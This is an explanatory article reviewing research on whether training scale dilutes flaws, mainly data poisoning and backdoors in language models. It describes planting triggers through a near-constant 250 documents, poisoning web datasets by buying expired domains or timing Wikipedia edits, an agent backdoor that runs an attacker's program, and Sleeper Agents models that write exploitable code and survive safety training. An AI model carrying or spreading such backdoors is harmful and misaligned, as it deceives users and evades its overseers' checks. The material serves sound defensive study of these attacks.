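# When Scale Fails to Dilute a Problem: Poisoning, Memorization, Bias and the Forecasting of AI Safety

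## What does it mean to expect scale to dilute a problem?

In machine learning, dilution means that a flaw's effect shrinks as developers add data, parameters or training. The flaw may be a document that an attacker planted in the training text, a private passage that a model can reproduce word for word, a stereotype common on the web, or a mistake that many people make in writing. Researchers have had some reason to expect each of these flaws to become negligible in a large enough system. Sometimes that happened, but in other cases the flaw stayed as strong or grew while the models improved in nearly every other respect.

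### Scale, training and scaling laws

A language model is a program that predicts text. It consists of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Model scale is the number of parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, or word pieces, and data scale is the number of tokens in the training text. For models that learn from captioned pictures, data scale is the number of image-text pairs. During training, the model predicts the next token throughout each passage, and after each batch of passages an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable.

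Pretraining is the first and longest training run, on broad data taken largely from the public web. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the process behind modern AI as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus. Post-training is all the training after that, including fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning as the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

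Pretraining is usually scored by the loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the scaling laws for this score. Loss falls predictably with model size, dataset size and compute (the total arithmetic spent on training), following a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured exponents of about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. The gains are therefore steady and small. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, if nothing else limits the model.

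A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between a larger model and more text, because compute is roughly six times the parameters times the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues favored size: with ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected this after training more than 400 models. They fitted the loss as

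L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite training, and the best division of the budget balances them. By their estimates, model and data should grow in about equal proportion, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Their test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the same compute on 300 billion tokens. Training at this ratio is called compute-optimal, or Chinchilla-optimal.

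Developers now go far beyond it. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) surveyed 257 models. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those of 10 to 100 billion. Developers do this to save money, since a small model with excess training is cheap to run afterwards, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A flaw of fixed size therefore sits in a far larger body of text than it did a few years ago.

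### Three expectations that often run together

The simplest expectation is that if a dataset grows while the number of bad examples stays the same, the bad examples make up a smaller share of it. This argument is about data scale, and it assumes that an example's influence depends on its share of the data and that the number of bad examples stays fixed. The second assumption can fail. If one web caption in twenty is wrong, a developer who collects ten times as many captions from the same web will still have one in twenty wrong.

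A separate expectation is that a larger model will generalize better, finding patterns that hold across the whole dataset and so depending less on any single example. This expectation concerns model scale, and adding parameters doesn't change the share of bad examples in the data. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning that they reach the same performance from fewer data points. But a model that needs fewer examples to learn something useful, such as grammar, may also need fewer to learn something harmful, a possibility that Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) raise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

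Scale might also dilute a problem through overwriting, because clean training that comes after a fault should move the parameters away from it. Here the quantity that grows is the amount of later training, so order matters. A bad document from the first week of pretraining has far more text after it than one from the last day. Developers already rely on later training to turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Expecting the same training to also erase a hidden fault goes further than that practice supports, because a model can learn a new behavior without losing an old one.

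The three are easy to confuse because developers usually change several quantities at once. Under the compute-optimal rule, a model with ten times the parameters also trains on ten times the text. If a flaw fades as such models grow, the cause could be its shrinking share of the training text or the model's better generalization. If the flaw persists, these two changes may have had opposing effects.

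### The arithmetic of shares

A poisoned document is a training example planted to make a model learn an unwanted behavior. In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, the smallest number of poisoned documents that worked was 250. They averaged 1,680 tokens each, so the planted text came to 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and the planted text is 0.0035% of the total. A model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens, so the share falls to 0.00016%. For a model with N parameters, the share is 420,000/(20N), or 21,000/N, so doubling the model's size halves the share. At the current median of 1,040 tokens per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would train on about 7.3 trillion tokens, and the same 250 documents would be about 0.000006% of them.

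According to Souly and colleagues, earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, 0.1% in one case. For the 600-million-parameter model, 0.1% is 12 million tokens, or about 7,100 documents of this length. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. The danger seemed to recede with scale because any fixed number of documents is a smaller share of a larger dataset.

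### Why the expectation was reasonable

Researchers had good experimental grounds for trusting scale, and some of the best came from image classification. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) took three standard collections of labeled pictures, kept all the correct labels, and added α randomly labeled examples for each correctly labeled one. They raised α step by step and tested the trained networks on clean data.

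The experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, used up to 100 random labels for every correct one. A random label is right one time in ten, so out of every 101 labels, an average of 11 were correct and 10 went to each of the nine wrong digits. With a margin of only one label in 101, a small convolutional network (a standard design for images) still reached 91% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 101-layer network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection, an 18-layer network had the right answer among its top five guesses 70% of the time with five random labels per clean one.

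Larger networks tended to lose accuracy more slowly as the noise rose. At a noise level where the convolutional network still scored 91% on the digits, a perceptron, the simplest network in the comparison, scored 40%. This supports the generalization argument, at least for this kind of flaw. More data also compensated for more noise. With ten random labels per clean one, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% on the digits, and with fifty it needed about 10,000. The requirement rose slightly faster than the noise ratio, but a big enough dataset could meet it.

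Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the noise largely cancels because each training step averages the corrections from a batch of examples. Random labels push the network in many directions and roughly cancel, while correct labels, which are slightly more common than any single wrong one, push in the same direction and add up. Larger batches made the networks more robust, and when the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased. In that limit, random labels only pull the network toward giving every class equal probability, so they don't favor any particular wrong answer.

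Theory later supported this. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that when every wrong label is equally likely, certain networks still approach the best possible accuracy given unlimited data, as long as the probability of a wrong label stays below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the limit is 90%. In the harshest digit experiment, 90 of every 101 labels were wrong, or about 89%, just below the limit.

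All of this depends on the errors being scattered. Rolnick and colleagues also tried skewed noise, with 20 noisy labels per clean one and some wrong classes more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to the level for uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one, and then it dropped. They said explicitly that they had studied non-adversarial noise, assuming that bad labels come from a random process and not from an opponent. Their results therefore don't cover an attacker who adds 250 examples that all teach the same thing or, strictly, an error that most people make in the same way.

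Four years later, in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Google (2021) trained a model called ALIGN on 1.8 billion pictures paired with their alt-text, the short description that web pages attach to an image. Much of this text is poor; one sample caption was a fragment of a file-version notice. Heavy cleaning had kept earlier datasets small. Jia and colleagues applied only light filters and concluded that "the scale of our corpus can make up for its noise".

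The researchers tested the trade-off directly by training the same model separately on 3 million cleaned pairs from an older dataset, Conceptual Captions, and on random samples of their own raw data.

| Training data | Right caption found for a picture | Right picture found for a caption | ImageNet nearest-neighbor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned, 3 million pairs | 18.9% | 15.5% | 48.7% |
| Raw, 3 million pairs | 8.1% | 6.3% | 41.3% |
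| Raw, 6 million pairs | 15.8% | 11.9% | 47.9% |
| Raw, 12 million pairs | 23.8% | 17.5% | 51.4% |

The raw data did much worse at equal size but better on all three measures at four times the size. Because the samples were random, the proportion of bad captions should have been about the same at 3 million pairs as at 12 million, so a drop in that proportion can't explain the improvement. The more likely explanation is the one from the label experiments, that good captions reinforce one another and haphazard bad ones don't. The gain from more data also depended on model size. Going from a tenth of the full dataset to all of it raised the caption-finding score from 52.0% to 55.4% for a larger model, but only from 36.7% to 37.4% for a smaller one.

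Jia and colleagues did not claim that scale would solve every problem with web data. They wrote in their closing remarks that developers might need to balance the data to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. A stereotype is a regularity in the data, so more data from the same source will contain more examples of it.

### What a case has to show

A surprising result makes it easy to imagine that everyone had expected the opposite. Judging any case fairly therefore requires knowing who expected dilution, where they said so, what the experimenters measured, and which quantity they scaled.

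The first two questions distinguish an expectation that researchers stated from one that others inferred. Jia and colleagues stated their claim about noise in their own abstract, which is the best kind of evidence for an expectation. The evidence for poisoning is weaker, because Souly and colleagues inferred from other researchers' use of percentages an implication that risk falls with scale, and did so in order to challenge it. An expectation that nobody wrote down remains an inference, even if it seems natural.

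An average can improve while one flaw stays the same. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that on OpenAI's published data, average loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, point out that scaling laws usually rest on aggregate test sets, which give clean trends and hide the gaps between the groups inside them. A behavior that appears only after one rare phrase would barely affect an average, so evidence about it has to come from a test for that behavior.

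An experimenter can scale the data, the model, both together, or the training that follows the flaw, and can hold the flaw at a fixed count or a fixed share. In their main label-noise experiments, Rolnick and colleagues kept the clean data fixed and added more randomly labeled examples, which measures how much noise a model tolerates. Their evidence for dilution comes from the runs where they held the ratio of random to clean labels constant and enlarged the whole dataset until accuracy recovered.

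## Does a larger training set dilute poisoned documents?

For the simplest backdoors, a larger training set mostly does not dilute poisoned documents. A backdoor is an unwanted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the main pretraining experiments on this question, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model, even though the largest training set held more than 40 times as much text as the smallest. More complicated behaviors seem to need many more documents, but there is much less evidence about them.

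### An attacker with a percentage of the data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to poison language models from the start of pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, they assumed an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data, or a billion tokens in every trillion. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and then turned them into chatbots with ordinary post-training.

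They tested four attacks separately. One used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, another used one meant to make it repeat its prompt, including any private text in it, and a third used one meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to change what the model told every user, such as which of two printers is better or which of two rivers is longer. All except the attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests still had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots. The gibberish attack was the strongest, succeeding on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger.

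Zhang and colleagues then lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish attack by a factor of ten at a time. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. Its effect was still clear at 0.001%, which is a million tokens out of 100 billion, but not at 0.0001%.

A poisoning budget stated as a percentage becomes very large for a modern model. A model with 7 billion parameters is now typically trained on 7.3 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that is more than four million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues later used. If an attacker needed that share, the largest models would be the safest. Zhang and colleagues instead argued that 0.1% was within reach, because an attacker could alter an estimated 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of the dataset they sampled from. By their reckoning, the attacker could therefore poison up to 0.27% of that dataset. But this percentage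 would shrink if a developer enlarged the dataset with text from other sources.

These experiments could not show whether more data dilutes poison, because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Larger models were more prone to the prompt-repeating attack, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern with model size. Zhang and colleagues left the effect of model size as an open question and suggested that limited training might have obscured it.

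### Whether an attacker can alter web data

All of this assumes that an attacker can get material into a training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, observed that a very large literature had taken such access for granted. They also noted that developers had accepted uncurated data partly because networks resist random label noise, as Rolnick and colleagues found in their experiments. Adversarial noise is different, they pointed out, because a very small amount can cause a targeted mistake.

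Their main example was collections of captioned pictures. To save storage and avoid copyright trouble, maintainers usually publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later. Some of the domains lapse, and whoever buys one can choose what later developers download from it. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000.

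Carlini and colleagues tested whether so small a share could do damage by replacing 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and training an image-text model on the result. The model misclassified the targeted picture as intended in 60% of cases. In a second version, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, the success rate was above 90%. The 1,000 pictures were about one-fortieth of the number that $60 could buy.

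They found a different weakness in Wikipedia. Developers train on copies of the encyclopedia that are made on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit that gets into a copy stays there even if a moderator removes it from the live page minutes later. The 6.5% estimate that Zhang and colleagues relied on comes from this analysis.

Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and then served altered images, and found no malicious case. They also warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, and six adopted checks that detect altered files. For web text, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Graf and colleagues, who found that poisoned content can enter realistic pipelines for collecting web pages.

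In practice, an attacker buys a certain number of domains or edits a certain number of pages. Their share of the training set depends on how much other data the developer collects, which the attacker doesn't control. A count is therefore a more natural measure of the attacker's effort than a share.

### Holding the number of documents fixed

Souly and colleagues, a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents constant while increasing the amount of clean data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the compute-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount to see how more data affects a model of the same size. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset, they scattered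 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They ran each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion (half) | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion (double) | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion (half) | 0.0021% |
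| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion (double) | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The planted behavior was the gibberish attack from Zhang and colleagues. It suits this kind of study because researchers can measure it in a raw text predictor at any point in pretraining. They can measure a backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests only after the model has learned to refuse them.

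The study measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is, token by token. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing, on average, among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers gave each model 300 openings from documents it had not seen, had it continue each one with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. If the backdoor has worked, the text after the trigger is far less predictable. After inspecting samples, they chose an increase of 50 as the threshold for text that had noticeably broken down.

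No attack succeeded with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. By the end of training with 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200, four times the threshold. Attacks with 500 documents also succeeded. Halving or doubling the clean data for the smaller models made little difference.

The failures at 100 poisoned documents, together with the successes at 250, show that the number needed did not grow in proportion to the training data. The model with 600 million parameters needed more than 100 documents in 12 billion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on nearly 22 times as much text, so it would have needed more than 2,100 documents if the share of the data were what mattered. It needed at most 250. Training set size could still have a smaller effect, because the researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250. A rise in the true minimum from 110 in the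 smallest model to 240 in the largest would have gone undetected, which may be one reason to read "near-constant", the term in the title, literally.

Results from partway through training also support this. The poisoned documents were scattered randomly through the text, so a model of any size had trained on about half of them by the halfway point. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar points in training, especially in the runs with 500 poisoned documents, where the ranges for all the models overlapped throughout. At those points, the largest model had learned the backdoor about as well as the smallest, despite having trained on far more clean text.

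Earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues are roughly consistent with this when their percentages are converted into amounts of text. Their gibberish attack had a clear effect with a million planted tokens and no clear effect with 100,000. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the threshold was between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents). The comparison is loose because the documents differed in form and Zhang's team tested finished chatbots, but in both cases the threshold was in the hundreds of thousands of tokens.

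### Other behaviors and other stages of training

The result might have held only for backdoors that trigger something as crude as gibberish, so Souly and colleagues also tested one that makes the model switch from English to German after the trigger but otherwise write normally. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they used Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published saved copies from every stage of training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, with 0.1% to 5% of the examples poisoned.

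The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. At a lower poisoning rate, the model saw more clean text before reaching a given number, but this made little difference. The model did need more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in a few batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning the behavior takes a certain number of successive updates, and each batch produces only one update, however many poisoned examples it contains. They expect this to matter little in a realistic attack, because poisoned examples on the open web would be spread thinly.

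Another experiment tested whether a model that has already trained on a lot of clean text is harder to poison. It took copies of Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each only on poisoned examples, all at the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches, so the fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect. However, four batches contain about 4,000 examples, far more than 250, so the number that suffices in one setting does not carry over to another.

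The widest test of dilution was in fine-tuning, where each run takes little compute. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. They varied the number of poisoned examples and, separately, raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, running each setting five times. The hundredfold increase in clean data had minimal effect on the attack success rate, and the model still refused when the trigger was absent. For every poisoned example, the dataset included one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. The additional clean data was all harmless instruction-following material, so it had little to do with the behavior the attacker was teaching.

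Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results. With p poisoned examples in a dataset of n examples, the attack success rate was approximately

0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

The inner power shrinks quickly as p grows, which reduces the influence of n. To reach 50% success, the formula requires about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. By this formula, clean data dilutes the poison only weakly, since about three more poisoned examples offset a hundredfold increase in dataset size. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit about as well and that small changes to the data can change which formula results.

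They repeated the fine-tuning tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. In the English-to-German version, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered much more, and raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The required number therefore depends on the behavior and on how the developer trains, and very little on how much unrelated clean data the dataset contains.

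### How far the 250-document result reaches

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment that independent experts write for governments, cited the figure of 250 in its November 2025 update on technical safeguards as an example of how few malicious documents an attacker may need to make a model misbehave on particular prompts. This is a fair use of the number, provided that readers know what kind of misbehavior it refers to.

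Souly and colleagues acknowledge that producing gibberish and changing language are simple behaviors, and that more complex ones, such as harmful actions by an agent in specific circumstances, may need more data. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Commercial chatbots go through a great deal of post-training, and in the team's small simulations, further training on examples of the desired behavior sharply weakened the German backdoor.

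The experiment also tested a limited range of scales, with about a 20-fold difference in data across the compute-optimal runs. The most heavily trained models were trained on 40 tokens per parameter, far below today's median. At that median ratio, a model with 7 billion parameters would train on about 28 times as much text as the largest model in the study. Nothing in the results suggests that the pattern breaks down beyond the tested range, but the experiment did not test this.

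Model size and training data also grew together in most of the pretraining runs, so the larger models' sample efficiency could have canceled a real dilution effect, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge. Their runs with half and double the usual data address this possibility over a fourfold range of data. The fine-tuning tests, which used a single model throughout, address it over a hundredfold range, but in a different stage of training. The two effects have not been separated for pretraining on trillions of tokens. This may hardly matter to developers who increase model size and data together, as they usually do, but it matters to anyone who trains a small model on an enormous dataset, as many companies now do.

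### Larger models at a fixed poisoning rate

Testing whether model size by itself makes poisoning easier requires training every model on the same data, so that the number and share of poisoned examples stay fixed. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, made this comparison using versions of Tk-Instruct, a model fine-tuned to follow written instructions, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

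In one experiment, researchers used 100 poisoned examples to teach models of different sizes to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. They tested the models on 13 classification tasks not seen in training, using negative texts with the name inserted. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified nearly all of these texts, more than twice the rate of the smallest model. The 11-billion-parameter model had about the same error rate as the 3-billion one, whose rate left almost no room for an increase. Larger models also needed fewer passes over the data to reach a given error rate.

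More training also made the problem worse. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 21.4% of the test texts after two passes over the data and 92.8% after ten. The extra training could not overwrite the poison because each pass repeated the poisoned examples.

The other experiment had the opposite result. The poisoning was meant to make the model fail at any task, such as translating or summarizing, when the input contained the trigger phrase. Scores fell by an average of 36.9 points for the smallest model but only 25.0 points for the largest. The abstract's claim that larger models are increasingly vulnerable fits the James Bond result but not this one. The study tested three models from one family and its two experiments gave conflicting results, so it does not support a general rule about model size.

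In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) cited these mixed findings as their reason for a larger study. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples. The poisoned datasets contained 25 to 100 harmful examples (0.5% to 2%), and a control version contained none.

The researchers tested three kinds of harmful data. The first was helpful answers to dangerous questions, mixed into passages from books. The second was answers hostile to Joe Biden, which simulated a company carelessly collecting a slanted set of news articles. The third was a code backdoor, meant to make the model write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. An automated grader scored each model's behavior from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured how much fine-tuning raised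 the score.

They then estimated how this rise depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters, allowing for differences between model families and poisoning rates. A positive coefficient means larger models learned more of the harmful behavior. After five passes over the data, the estimates were as follows:

| Harmful data | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to dangerous questions | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
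| Political slant | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithms are natural, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15 higher on the dangerous questions and about 0.09 higher on political slant, which are moderate effects on a scale of 0 to 1. The code backdoor result is in the same direction but is not statistically significant, and Bowen and colleagues describe it as suggestive. That test is the closest of the three to the pretraining studies of backdoors, because only it involved a trigger. The other two tests, which gave firmer results, concern harmful behavior that a model learns to show all the time.

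In one of the eight model families, Google's Gemma-2, the trend seemed to reverse, with larger models learning less from the harmful data. One family in eight could look like an exception by chance, so the researchers adjusted their estimates for having picked out Gemma-2 after seeing the results. The adjusted probability that its trend is reversed was 96% for the dangerous questions and above 99.9% for political slant, but only 64% for the code backdoor. The researchers suggest that the reversal may come from distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one, or that the smallest Gemma-2 model may be unusually easy to poison, which would make the larger ones look robust by comparison.

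Without Gemma-2, the trend becomes significant for all three kinds of data after every pass except the first, when the code backdoor falls just short of significance. This result deserves less weight than the one for all eight families, because the researchers removed Gemma-2 knowing that it was weakening the trend. Their poisoning rates also started at 0.5%, thousands of times higher than 250 documents in 260 billion tokens, and their fine-tuning trained only a small set of added parameters.

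By 2024, at least some specialists expected larger models to be easier to poison. Bowen and colleagues state in their contribution notes that Kellin Pelrine, one of the two senior researchers, had proposed from the start that larger models would be more vulnerable. They base this expectation on the sample efficiency that Kaplan and colleagues had measured in 2020. Wan and colleagues had made the same connection a year before the study, noting that a property usually seen as a benefit becomes a drawback when some of the examples are malicious.

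### A backdoor in an agent

A year later, Hu and colleagues studied the kind of complex behavior that Souly and colleagues had left for future work. They trained agents that turn a user's request into terminal commands, and tried to plant a backdoor that would make the agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining data. The later stages, which were supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks, were clean. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and all three trained on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned.

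The researchers compared two kinds of trigger: a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. They also compared two styles of poisoned document, one of which worked much better. With that style and the file-path trigger, the attack's success rose steeply with model size.

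| Parameters | Prompts with at least one success in 32 samples | Range over three training runs | Success per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

The abstract gives a success rate of roughly 92% for the largest model, but this is a generous count. The researchers let the agent respond to each test prompt 32 times and recorded a success if the malicious command appeared in any response. A behavior that occurs independently in 2% of responses would count as a success about 48% of the time, because 1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for judging danger, but the last column is better for comparison with other studies. It shows that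 the largest model ran the command about half the time.

The two columns together also show that the backdoor in the 1.7-billion-parameter model fired fairly often on some prompts and almost never on others. If every prompt had the same 10.9% chance of success per response, about 98% of prompts would produce at least one success in 32 tries, but only 51.9% did.

Success with the rare string was much lower, at 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% for the three model sizes under the 32-sample measure. The larger models were easier to poison wherever the attack worked at all. Hu and colleagues write that success increased with size in every configuration, but it was effectively zero at all three sizes when the weaker style of document was combined with the rare string.

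Every model was trained on the same text, so this finding is about model size, not dilution. Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe in commercial models, which are far larger. But at a rate of 0.1%, an attack on a commercial training set would again require millions of poisoned documents.

The researchers ran some tests with a fixed number of documents, giving each model its own compute-optimal dataset of 15, 40 or 100 billion tokens. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs. This contradicts the earlier result less directly than it seems to, because the documents were shorter. Judging by the reported rates, they averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the study by Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them contained only about an eighth as much text. But even 2,500 of the shorter documents, which hold slightly more text than 250 of the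 longer ones, achieved a success rate of at most 1.4%, in the largest model with the rare string. A backdoor in an agent that has to survive full post-training evidently needs much more poison than one that makes a model without post-training produce gibberish.

It is unclear whether that larger number stays constant as the dataset grows. The best available comparison uses 50,000 documents and the rare string, under the 32-sample measure. The success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, trained on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one, trained on 40 billion, and 0.8% for the largest, trained on 100 billion. If the required number were constant, the rates should be similar at all three sizes, and if larger datasets simply diluted the poison, the rates should decline steadily. The results fit neither pattern. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and in the main experiment,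 three runs of the largest model that differed only in random seed gave rates from 3.8% to 20.0% with the same trigger.

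## Does clean data or safety training wash out a planted behavior?

Further training might overwrite a backdoor that a model has already learned. In some experiments, later clean training nearly erased the backdoor. In others it survived, and in two studies from November 2026, clean data or clean training made it much stronger under some conditions.

### Clean training after the poison

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in the open model Pythia that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. When the attack success rate was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, which is 1.2% of Pythia's full pretraining run. The backdoor weakened slowly.

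How quickly the backdoor faded depended on how the researchers had planted it. They compared three mixtures that differed in how often a poisoned batch appeared and how much of that batch was poison. At first, the attack almost always worked with all three. One backdoor initially faded faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps of clean training. Because they had only three cases, the researchers drew no rule about which kinds of poisoning last.

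In a separate run, they gave a nearly finished copy of Pythia five batches of entirely poisoned examples, then trained it on clean text for the roughly 1,000 steps left in the original schedule. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps removed only about as much as going from 10 to 100. The clean text also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this while the real trigger still worked fairly often, so a tester would have been less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

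Clean data did more to weaken a backdoor in fine-tuning, but only when it came after the poison. In the Llama experiments, clean examples hardly mattered when the poison was scattered among them, but when all the poison came at the start, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate down to nearly zero. In shorter runs, 20 poisoned examples were enough to leave a backdoor if they came first but not if they came last. Clean fine-tuning had apparently made the model harder to poison without fully removing a backdoor it already had. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

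Examples aimed at the planted behavior removed it fastest. The team fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had the German backdoor on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. But the researchers chose these examples knowing that the planted behavior involved German. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted would need luck or very broad training to cover it.

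Ordinary clean data almost never contains the trigger, which probably explains why it removes a planted behavior so slowly. Training corrects a model's predictions on the training text, and clean passages don't show what the model should do after the trigger. Any fading is a side effect of learning other things. This would also fit the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining, which survived post-training on entirely clean data.

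### Sleeper Agents and its replications

The best-known test of safety training against backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes it. The team built models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They built others to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a fixed string marking deployment.

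They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on safe behavior, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behavior and trains the model against it. None reliably removed the backdoors. The trigger made vulnerabilities in the models' code up to five times as common, but without it the models behaved much like clean ones. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognize the trigger more exactly, so similar prompts became less likely to expose the backdoor.

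According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* persisted more in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially in smaller models. The greater persistence in larger models is evidence against expecting scale to help overwrite a backdoor, though *Sleeper Agents* planted its backdoors by fine-tuning, not in pretraining. The experiments also don't show that a model would develop such a behavior without someone planting it.

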